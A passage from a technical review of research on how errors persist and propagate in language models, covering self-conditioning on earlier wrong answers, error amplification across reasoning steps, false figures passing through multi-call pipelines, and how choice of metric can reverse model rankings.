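P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on decisive tokens, and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest, which they expect to approach zero as the context grows. In long texts, the chance of success then depends on how the number of decisive tokens, k, grows with the total number of tokens, n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k grows with the square root of n, success falls faster than a power of n but slower than exponentially. If k stops growing, the risk of failure stops growing too.

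The evidence Arbuzov and colleagues cite suggests that 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, but it doesn't show whether that share stays the same in longer texts. If it does, the number of these decisive tokens, k, grows in proportion to the length of the text, n, and the decay is still exponential. If 9% of tokens were decisive and the model had a 1% error rate on those and none on the others, it would get half of its texts right at about 766 tokens, compared with 69 if the 1% rate applied to every token. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their curves from other people's findings and that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on one benchmark.

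### How strongly one step reacts to another

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, measure how much a small error in one step can disturb later ones. They treat each step's output as a vector. The Jacobian Jᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the matrix of derivatives of the output at step t with respect to the output of step i, taken where all the earlier steps are correct. Its spectral norm, ‖Jᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch an error. An error can reach step t directly or through the steps in between, so the measure adds up all the routes:

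ρᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = ‖Jᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾‖ + Σₖ ‖Jₖ⁽ᵗ⁾‖ ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, for k from i + 1 to t − 1

Each norm in the formula is the largest over all inputs. The error amplification factor of a T-step solution is the sum of ρᵢ⁽ᵀ⁾ over all steps before the last. If each step depends only on the one before it, an error grows 6.2-fold over ten steps when the norm is 1.2 and shrinks to about a tenth of its original size when the norm is 0.8.

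Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a model's final loss can be when it continues from its own steps instead of the correct ones. The limit is the sum of the errors at each step, weighted by these factors and a constant, plus a second-order term. They computed it from embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, for small models they had fine-tuned on graph problems with up to six steps. The limit rose with the actual loss. It was about 8 times the actual increase in loss for Qwen-1.5B, but 100,000 to a million times the increase for Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, so it can't predict how many answers an error will make wrong. The derivatives also describe small changes, whereas writing 92 instead of 96 replaces one token with another. And a model must be somewhat sensitive to its earlier results to use them.

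### Running totals with false histories

Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning directly, with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its value, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total.

They score each update against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the model makes a mistake in the second turn:

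| Word and value | True total | Model's total | Update counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | Right |
| coach, −31 | 57 | 67 | Wrong |
| doubt, −64 | −7 | 3 | Right |
| cable, −32 | −39 | −29 | Right |

The last three totals are wrong because of a single wrong update. Turn accuracy scores the updates, so it counts only new errors, as a test of self-conditioning requires. It can't measure recovery, though. If the model had returned to the true total of −39 in the last turn, turn accuracy would have counted the correction as a second error.

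With thinking off, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except the two with 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect in the first turn, which is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When the user supplied the values and the models only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from combining the lookup with keeping the total.

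Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, a drop between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. Length is the same for every history at turn 100, so if accuracy there is lower after more errors, the errors are responsible. Difficulty can't explain this difference, because the experimenters chose which answers were wrong.

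Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after one containing errors. Studies disagree about how model size affects the persistence of errors more generally.

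Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A record full of wrong totals is a set of bad examples, and a model that continues the pattern will produce more wrong totals.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, ran a similar experiment within a single answer. The model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They corrupted correct letters or fixed wrong ones in the part already written, then had the model write the next letter again. Corruption lowered accuracy and fixing raised it, though by less. Errors anywhere in the answer mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters. This isn't propagation, because no letter of the answer depends on another.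 The model may instead have lost its place in the sequence because it could no longer match its own last few letters to the input.

The length of the answer had a separate effect, which reached 95% of its full size after about 67 letters. Amit and colleagues regard length as the lesser influence because its effect levels off. But allowing for earlier errors reduced the estimated drop in accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.43, so most of the early decline is associated with length. This estimate relies on statistical adjustment because they didn't vary length experimentally. The paper also reports that accuracy is only about 50% once 15% of the earlier items are wrong, but difficulty could explain this result because it comes from unaltered answers to six kinds of task.

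The effect also occurs outside mechanical tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts in the context of 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 10% to 20%, and the errors in the new solutions were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models received maths problems a piece at a time and did worse when their own earlier replies stayed in the conversation. In some cases, a detail a model invented in one reply carried through several more and led to a wrong answer.

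The evidence is weaker for agents. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent might do that because it has not found a better option.

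### Why thinking seems to remove the effect

With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the models were trained to think through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The other is that the experiment's software deleted the thinking text after each turn, so the models worked out each answer without seeing their earlier reasoning.

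Which explanation is right matters for systems that keep the thinking text, such as Claude. Errors in retained thinking should do little harm if training removed the effect, but they could bring the effect back if it disappeared because the thinking text was deleted.

The direct test would be to leave flawed thinking in Qwen3's record. Sinha and colleagues did something similar with Gemma 3, which they prompted to reason step by step. When they removed the earlier reasoning, the model stopped reasoning. When they filled the record with program-generated reasoning, some of it flawed, errors again lowered accuracy. But Gemma differed from Qwen3 both in its training and in what stayed in the record, and either difference could explain the result.

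With thinking off, Gemma 3 12B did better as more of the older turns were cut from its record. This fits the explanation that removing past errors helps, but a shorter record also has less text. *LEAD* (2026) partly separates the two effects by comparing a shortened context with a task split into isolated steps. Isolation mattered more than length, though the model still needed some nearby context to correct errors.

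Deleting the thinking text can also lower scores. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3% to 5% on tasks in which the model calls software tools over several turns. The models evidently use their thinking from earlier turns. The experiment didn't include planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the models would also pick up mistakes from that thinking.

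The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues read the thinking text and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Without using its last total, a model would have to add up all the words again, which would give the true total. But the published rule counts the true total as a wrong update when the previous total was false. Accuracy stayed stable, so either the models did start from the last total, or the team scored this experiment differently. In the first case the models carry the old error forward without adding new ones, and in the second they correct it.

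Prompting models to verify the previous total before each update helped less than thinking did. The Gemma models improved at first, but then they filled their context with checks and their accuracy collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Hazard by component

A turn in a real task often has several parts, and they needn't fail for the same reason. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each one, the model had to write:

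- a counter that goes up by one
- the record's code in capitals
- the sum of two numbers
- a copied token.

If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of giving the sum. Its answers stayed in the record, right or wrong.

Serval calculates a separate hazard for each component by dividing the number of first errors by the number of steps at which a first error was still possible. In 20 runs, the counter had no errors in 8,000 steps. The hazard for the code and the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. For duplicates, it rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps (7 errors in 3,713) to 1.1% afterwards (12 in 1,063). A combined error rate would have suggested that the model slowly gets worse overall, although only the hazard for duplicates clearly rose.

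Self-conditioning may not explain the whole rise, because the task also got harder. Duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier can occur only late in the ledger. The model got no worse at catching duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. It wrongly reported new codes as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times after. Serval then counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, where self-conditioning is impossible. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that much of the rise has a cause other than self-conditioning.

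Next, Serval inserted extra text before each record, and the counter, which had previously made no errors, failed in every run. The table shows results from the second of the two machines, which were similar to those from the first.

| Text before each record | Wrong counters in 8,000 lines | Errors in the code or sum | Of these, hidden by the original scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58 | 0 |
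| Irrelevant text | 5,072 | 44 | 22 |
| List of codes already seen | 6,732 | 43 | 38 |

The last column shows the flaw in the first analysis. The software gave each line a single label and checked the counter before the code and the sum. Once the counter was off, it labelled every later line a counter error, even if the sum was wrong too. With the list of codes, 38 of the 43 errors in the code or sum were hidden this way, so the first analysis found that the list made the model significantly better at codes and sums (p = 0.0002). After an outside review, Serval scored each component separately and found no significant improvement (p = 0.71).

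Any scheme that gives each step only one label risks letting one error hide others in the same step. A persistent error, such as a counter that stays wrong, can hide other errors for the rest of the run.

### A counter that is wrong by ten

To test whether a single false entry persists, Serval raised the counter by 10 in the model's own answer at about step 100 before adding that answer to the model's history. It changed nothing else and let the model continue to step 200. Serval checked the counter 16 to 20 steps after the change.

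In all 20 runs the counter was still 10 too high. The model could have noticed the mistake from the record, where the counter had gone up by one about a hundred times and then jumped by 11. In another 20 runs, each later message included a reminder of the true value, "last valid counter = N". The counter returned to the right value in all of them, usually at the next step and always within two.

The false counter persisted but didn't lead to new mistakes. Each line added one to the line before, as the instructions required, so the updates would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' rule, but every one is wrong compared with the true count. The two studies therefore measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

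Repeating the reminder may be important. In a further experiment, irrelevant text came before every record, and the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. With a reminder before every record it never went wrong, while neutral text of the same length didn't help (19 of 20 runs went wrong). Serval also tried giving the reminder only once, just after the first error. This could be tested in 15 runs:

| After a single reminder | Runs |
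|---|---|
| The counter never recovered | 5 |
| It recovered for fewer than five steps | 1 |
| It recovered and later went wrong again | 4 |
| It recovered and stayed right to step 200 | 4 |
| Too few steps remained to tell | 1 |

In the five runs with no recovery, the model continued from its own wrong number as if the reminder weren't there. The irrelevant text was still disrupting the counter in all 15 runs, so some of the relapses may be new errors rather than the old one returning. The reminders came from software that always had the true count, and an agent on a real task often has no such source. The results may not apply to models that think before answering, or to values that are harder to update than a counter.

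## Following an error that changes form between model calls

The false counter in Serval's ledger was easy to follow because it stayed a number in the same place on every line. Errors are harder to follow when a system divides a task among several model calls. Each call is a separate request to a model, often with its own role, and it may receive only the text that the previous call wrote. Suppose that four calls work on the pens problem, and that each school has a class of 19:

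| Call | Output with the error | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier had 92 pens. | The supplier had 96 pens. |
| 2 | 72 were left, so each school gets 18. | 76 were left, so each school gets 19. |
| 3 | Each class is one pen short. | Every pupil gets a pen. |
| 4 | The supplier should buy more pens. | The supplier has enough pens. |

A search for "92" finds the error only in the first output, although the final recommendation is wrong because of it.

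### What counts as the same error

One approach is to check whether a later output still makes the original claim. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) use a model to test for entailment, meaning whether one statement guarantees the truth of another. They first check for contradiction, then test entailment in both directions. If the output and the original claim entail each other, they are equivalent. If only the output entails the original, the output has added something, and if only the original entails the output, something is missing. If neither entails the other, the claim is lost.

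The experiment used claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as neither supported nor refuted. Each claim went through a chain of five model calls, and each call had to write a short summary for the next. The table shows the labels after the first and fifth calls for chains that used one small model throughout and for a chain of five different models.

| Label | Example, if the original is "The supplier had 92 pens" | One model | Five models |
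|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "The supplier's stock was 92 pens" | 74.7%, then 62.7% | 93.5%, then 31.3% |
| Expanded | "The supplier had 92 pens, all blue" | 10.0%, then 14.7% | 3.5%, then 28.9% |
| Contracted | "The supplier had some pens" | 3.0%, then 3.9% | 0.7%, then 6.7% |
| Contradicted | "The supplier had 96 pens" | 10.0%, then 11.4% | 1.9%, then 20.7% |
| Lost | "Each school gets 18 pens" | 2.3%, then 7.4% | 0.3%, then 12.3% |

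Claims changed more in the chain of five models, but the models always ran in the same order, so the effect of a particular model can't be separated from the effect of its position.

When each call also received a record of the claim's source and support, about 96% of claims were still equivalent to the originals at the end. Unsupported claims also remained almost unchanged, but were labeled as unsupported, so this figure doesn't mean that the record removed errors.

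The last row of the table shows the limit of this approach. "Each school gets 18 pens" is false because it was calculated from the incorrect 92, but neither it nor the statement containing the 92 entails the other. Entailment can therefore be used to trace a claim that later calls restate, but not one that they use in a calculation. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists reliable tracing of claims through such changes as an open problem. To measure propagation, it is better to count a later error as part of the earlier one if it disappears in a second run without the earlier error.

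### False figures in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar followed false figures through four model calls. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a narrative, and a Reviewer without access to the filings checks that the narrative is consistent. In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold appears as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the text. The paper calls the error's four states raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

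They changed 346 figures in the Researcher's output, mostly by 15% to 40%. In one version of the experiment, a program compared the numbers with the correct ones at each of the three handoffs and passed on a correction when it found a mismatch. The share of errors that the program missed is the escape probability: 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Multiplying these gives the predicted share that escapes all three checks:

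0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The product is the predicted share of errors that escape every check. The checks together caught 76.9% of errors, so 23.1% escaped, more than twice the prediction. The paper instead compares the prediction with the 16.2% of false figures that were still in the final report, and attributes the gap to rounding and reformatting that the checks missed.

Multiplying the escape probabilities gives the wrong result because the checks tended to miss the same errors. About 85 errors escaped the first check. If the checks had missed errors independently, the other two would have caught about 48 of them, but they caught only 5.

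The rise from 24.6% to 89.3% is also misleading. Each percentage is out of all 346 errors, including errors that had already disappeared from the text, often because of an earlier correction. The last column below excludes the errors that had disappeared, assuming that every figure the program caught was still in the text.

| Handoff | Escaped, of all errors | False figure still in the text | Escaped, of those still there |
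|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to Writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

Errors do seem harder to catch once the Writer has finished, but much less so than the published figures suggest.

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a first-order Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They don't test this assumption, but their appendix allows a rough check. In a version without corrections, a GPT-4o judge and a number-matching program examined the output of all four calls. At least one of them found 263 errors after the third call. For 250 of these, at least one had also found the error after the second call, and both missed only 2 of the 250 after the fourth. Both had missed the other 13 after the second call, and both missed 11 of those again after the fourth. If only the current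 state mattered, the two miss rates should be similar. Detection is only an indirect sign of an error's state, and 13 is a small number, but the difference is so large that the assumption looks wrong. Some errors are probably harder to detect throughout the chain.

In the same version, the share of errors that at least one detector found fell from 97.7% after the first call to 76.3% after the last. The paper treats the undetected errors as hidden in the final report, but some may no longer have been there. In a similar pipeline that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks, 39.3% of the false figures were absent from the final report. The Writer might have dropped a figure harmlessly, or kept the 8.3% rise and dropped the $71.2 billion figure it was based on. Searching for the original figure can't distinguish these cases.

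The paper concludes that checking at every handoff works far better than checking only at the end, with 16.2% of false figures surviving instead of 58.4%. But no model call followed the final check, so the errors it found could not be corrected. The comparison therefore mostly shows the benefit of correcting errors rather than of finding them early.

### When later calls filter errors out

Another team found that errors mostly shrank. They ran 500 cascades, half with two model calls and half with three, on ten topics from the Roman Empire to machine learning, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each call received the original prompt and all the earlier answers.

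The team split every answer into claims and matched each claim to the most similar one in the next answer, by comparing embeddings. Between one answer and the next, the tracked claims fared as follows:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still hallucinated | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim wrongly changed or removed | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

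In the three-call cascades, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale of 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later calls removed some true details along with the unsupported ones.

Part of the improvement comes from switching models. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for the first call, DeepSeek's to the second and Llama's to the third, so the models apparently always ran in that order. The team also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 on average when it went first and 0.326 to 0.338 when it went last. When GPT-5.3 is compared with itself in this way, the improvement is about 0.09 rather than 0.15.

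The figure for transformed claims may also be low because the method counts a claim as deleted when it has no close match in the next answer. A number that has become a conclusion could therefore be counted as deleted. Because the matching starts from claims in the earlier answer, the table doesn't include new errors that a later call introduces.

### How much each call contributes

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same question with and without an injected error instead of matching claims. A judge model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each call's input and output differ between the two runs. In the pens example, the outputs differ at all four calls, even where no number remains.

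They then estimate two things for each call: how much a change in earlier outputs alters its input, and how much a change in its input alters its output. In the simplest case these are two numbers, a and m:

change in input = a × change in previous output

change in output = m × change in input

If a is 1 throughout and m is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for three successive calls, then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the original change remains after the third call. Where an error can take several routes, the method adds the contributions from each route. The full version uses matrices because a factual error in the input may lead to a different kind of fault in the output.

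The method predicted well which conditions would let more of an error through. With three Qwen models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. The method was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The scores measure change, which isn't always for the worse, because the run without the injected error can contain its own mistakes.

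To separate a call's own fault from what it inherited, Yu and colleagues subtract the deterioration that earlier calls would explain:

own contribution = deterioration at this call − Σ (weight × deterioration at each earlier call that feeds it)

Suppose that the writer's output is 0.6 worse than in the normal run, the analyst's is 0.5 worse, and the weight is 0.8. The writer inherited 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from the analyst and contributed the remaining 0.2 itself. Negative results count as zero.

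In a test where the team disabled one call, this method identified that call 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the call with the largest change. The disabled call wrote only a placeholder, and the judge recorded whether real content was missing, not whether the content was true. The test therefore shows that the method can trace missing work, which may be much easier than tracing a plausible false claim.

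A more direct test is to correct the false claim and rerun everything after it. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for 141 protein questions that an AI agent had answered wrongly. Correcting one or more claims produced the right answer in 65 cases (46.1%). Among the 36 cases where the main problem was a false fact, it did so in 13 (36.1%).

These figures may be too high because the researchers could try several corrections until one worked. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements makes the task succeed. If a rerun succeeds by luck 10% of the time, at least one of five will succeed 41% of the time. Still, reruns are probably better than asking a model to read the record and name the faulty step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best accuracy for that approach is about 14% on one benchmark.

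### Separate calls and a single chain

An error can also change form within a single chain of thought. A model that writes 92 may later write only that each class is one pen short, and a scorer who searches for 92 would conclude that the error had disappeared. Comparing each step with a run that doesn't contain the error would avoid this problem here too.

Error persistence rates measured in a single chain of reasoning may not hold across model calls, because the question and earlier steps normally stay in the context within a chain, while a new call may have neither. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of losing context between calls, though it did not inject errors. Six models played small text-based games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight times and kept its whole history, or eight agents played once each and passed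 on a 300-character note. After eight games, the series of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. When each new agent received the full record, it did as well as the single agent, so starting a new call did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one.

Singh and Pawar's Reviewer couldn't look up Boeing's costs, but a model working in a single chain with the filings in its context could. The survival rates from their pipeline are therefore weak evidence of how long the same error would last in a single chain. The 500 cascades are closer to a single chain because every call kept the prompt and the earlier answers. But each later call read those answers as input to revise, and many models correct an error in a user's message more readily than the same error in their own reply. So a model may correct itself less often in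 a single chain than in the cascades.

A new call can also help by omitting earlier text. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, found that agents that each handled five steps of a ledger and passed on a summary did better than one agent working through 20, 50 or 100 steps. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a shorter context and how much from removing earlier errors that could cause self-conditioning.

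Reviewing work in a new session doesn't always make errors much easier to find. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than reviews in a new session.

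## Comparing persistence across models

Two experiments can rank the same models in opposite orders and both be right, because they count different things. For example, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong solution in the user's message or in the model's own reply and counted right final answers. Serval changed one counter in a long record and checked whether later lines were still wrong. The main designs compare as follows:

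| Design | Prompt format | Origin of the error | Scoring rule | Denominator | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session (Zhang and colleagues) | A question, then the model's supporting claim alone in a new session | Natural | The model rejects its own claim | Wrong answers | The model can recognise the claim as false |
| Successive claims (Chakrabarti) | A request for a long answer | Natural | The next claim is false | Claims after a false one, and claims after a true one | False claims tend to follow false claims |
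| Altered working (Jia and Mu, Aravindan and Kejriwal) | A partial solution with one false step | Injected | The final answer is wrong | Altered solutions | The step causes wrong answers, if there is an unaltered control |
| Two roles (Tsui) | A wrong solution in the user's message or the model's reply | Mostly injected | The final answer is right | Problems in each role | The role affects how often the model recovers |
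| Injected thinking (Yang and colleagues) | An opening for the model's thinking block | Another model's reasoning | The final answer is right | Questions, with and without the opening | The opening lowers accuracy |
| Controlled history (Sinha and colleagues) | A conversation with artificial earlier answers | Injected | The latest update is right, given the previous total | Updates at a fixed turn | Earlier errors cause new ones |
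| One false entry (Serval) | A long record with one changed value | Injected | The value is still wrong many steps later | Runs | The false value persists |
| Handoffs (Singh and Pawar) | The output of the previous model call | Injected | The false figure is in the final report | Injected figures | The figure survives the chain |

Results from different rows are easy to confuse. The separate-session check doesn't test repair, so a model that recognises 90% of its false claims in a new session might still repeat all of them in the original one.

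### How a ratio can reverse a ranking

Suppose that two models have these repair rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs errors in the user's message | 80% | 40% |
| Repairs errors in its own reply | 30% | 20% |
| Difference | 50 points | 20 points |
| Blind spot | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Model A corrects more of its own errors than the other model does, but it has a larger blind spot, which is the gap between how often a model corrects a user's errors and how often it corrects its own. The gap is larger only because Model A corrects far more of a user's errors than the other model does.

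The same reversal occurs in Tsui's results:

| Questions | Model | Right, error in user's message | Right, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% |
| Harder mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 26.2% | 69% |
| Logic puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 14.0% | 33% |

In both pairs, the model with the larger blind spot recovers from nearly twice as many errors in its own reply. Tsui also sets the blind spot to 0 when a model repairs none of the errors in the user's message, so a model that can't repair anything gets the same score as one that repairs everything.

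The blind spot is useful to a developer who wants to know how much ability a model has but doesn't use. Somebody choosing a model would care more about how often it makes errors and how often it repairs them. If model A makes an error on 20% of problems and repairs 30% of those errors, 14% of its solutions still contain one. If model B makes an error on 5% of problems and repairs 20% of them, the figure is 4%, so B is the safer choice despite its lower repair rate.

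Counting failures instead of successes can also reverse a ranking. Aravindan and Kejriwal measure robustness by dividing a model's accuracy after an altered solution by its accuracy after the original. These are two of their results for wrong sums, with the failure rates calculated from the accuracies:

| Model | Wrong after the original | Wrong after the wrong sum | Increase | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of failures |
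|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 7 points | 0.93 | 8.0 |
| Ministral 3B | 20% | 78% | 58 points | 0.28 | 3.9 |

The ratio of failures makes GPT-5.2 look twice as fragile as a model that gets most of the altered problems wrong. Its ratio of 8.0 also depends on a single failure after the original solutions, and a second would have halved it. Most of the other large models still do better than the small ones on either ratio, so the paper's general finding doesn't depend on which one is used.

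Aravindan and Kejriwal also report a ratio of 1.000 whenever a model did better after the alteration, which removes lucky gains but keeps unlucky losses. For irrelevant extra details, this lowers the average ratio from 0.996 to 0.991, roughly doubling the apparent harm.

### Converting relative risks into rates

Relative risk has the same weakness, because it grows as its denominator shrinks. Chakrabarti reports that in mixed answers, which contain both true and false claims, the rate of false claims after a true one falls from 74% to 29% as the models get larger. Over all answers, that rate falls to 23%, the relative risk is 2.85, and 65% of claims after a false one are false. Multiplying 2.85 by the 29% from mixed answers would wrongly put that last figure at 83%.

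In the mixed answers, the size of the effect depends on how one expresses it:

| Model | False after true | False after false | Ratio | Difference | Share of true claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points | 30% |

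The last column is the difference divided by the share of claims that are true after a true one. The same calculation gives the share of successful continuations that an injected error spoils. It attributes the whole difference to the earlier false claim, but hard topics could explain much of it, so these figures describe an association.

The 8B model is the worst of the four by the ratio, but the 1.7B model is the worst by the share of true claims lost. The three larger models are about equal by the difference. The plain rate of false claims after a false one is worst in the smallest model, at 80%, and falls to 50% in the largest. Chakrabarti separately counted the false claims that continued an unbroken run of false claims, and found 4,588 in the 0.6B model's answers and 1,448 in the 8B model's.

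The claim in the paper's title that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models is true of the ratio. But the 8B model's runs of false claims were much shorter than the 0.6B model's, and there were slightly fewer of them (650 compared with 763).

### What remains of the disagreement over size

Four of the studies seem to disagree about whether larger models handle errors better. They also tested different sizes and different kinds of error:

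| Study | Sizes, in parameters | Earlier text | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | 3 to 685 billion, plus closed models | A wrong sum in a partial solution | They lose less accuracy |
| Sinha and colleagues | 4 billion to about 1 trillion | Wrong totals in a conversation | They are more accurate after a correct history, but errors still lower their accuracy |
| Chakrabarti | 0.6 to 8 billion | Natural false claims | The ratio rises, but the difference levels off |
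| Yang and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Short irrelevant reasoning | They are less accurate |

The bigger model in Chakrabarti's relative-risk results has 8 billion parameters, so it would be one of the small models in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment. The two findings hardly conflict, because Chakrabarti measured relative risk in small models, while Aravindan and Kejriwal measured accuracy across a much wider range of model sizes.

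Size does seem to help in Aravindan and Kejriwal's results, at least with wrong sums. In their fitted line, the ratio of accuracies rises by 0.194 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the closed models' sizes are guesses of 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion parameters, because the companies behind them don't disclose the real figures. But the trend doesn't depend on those guesses, since the ratio also rises among the open-weight models, from 0.28 at 3 billion parameters to 0.95 at 109 billion, and then stays between 0.92 and 0.97. The open-weight models come from several companies and generations, so size isn't the only difference between them.

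But the wrong sums were probably in the user's message. The printed replies treat the partial solution as somebody else's work, and one says that a value was "incorrectly stated in the partial solution". Models recover from errors in that position much more often than from errors in their own reply. Tsui's results for errors in the model's own reply give a less consistent picture of size:

| Model, thinking off | One-step questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
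|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.8% | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9% | 19.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0% | 58.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 9.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% |

The larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models did better, although Qwen2.5 barely improved on the harder mathematics. In the Qwen3 family, the 32B model did worse than the 14B model on two of the three sets, and even the 235B model repaired few of the word problems. Where the error appears may therefore explain part of the disagreement over size.

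Thinking before answering matters much more than model size here. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B was right 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89.4% with it on. Comparing a small reasoning model with a large model that has thinking off would therefore show very little about the effect of size.

Sinha and colleagues write in their text that larger models are no less prone to self-conditioning, but in a figure caption that they are more prone to it. Both descriptions could fit the same data. For example, if errors in the history lowered a small model's accuracy from 60% to 45% and a large model's from 98% to 80%, the large model would lose more points (18 instead of 15) but a smaller share of its accuracy (18% instead of 25%), and it would be more accurate throughout. Under any of these measures, the largest models were nearly perfect after a correct history and still got worse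 when the history contained errors.

Their scoring rule penalises a model for returning to the true total, so it might also hide an advantage of larger models. This probably matters little with thinking off, because a model that replies with only a number has little chance of adding up a hundred values again.

The choice of measure can't explain the result from Yang and colleagues. When they injected the first tenth of the reasoning about an unrelated question, the larger models were less accurate than the smaller ones, even though they were more accurate without the injection. Dividing by each model's accuracy without the injection would make the larger models look even worse. The pattern also appeared in three model families, so it isn't peculiar to the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

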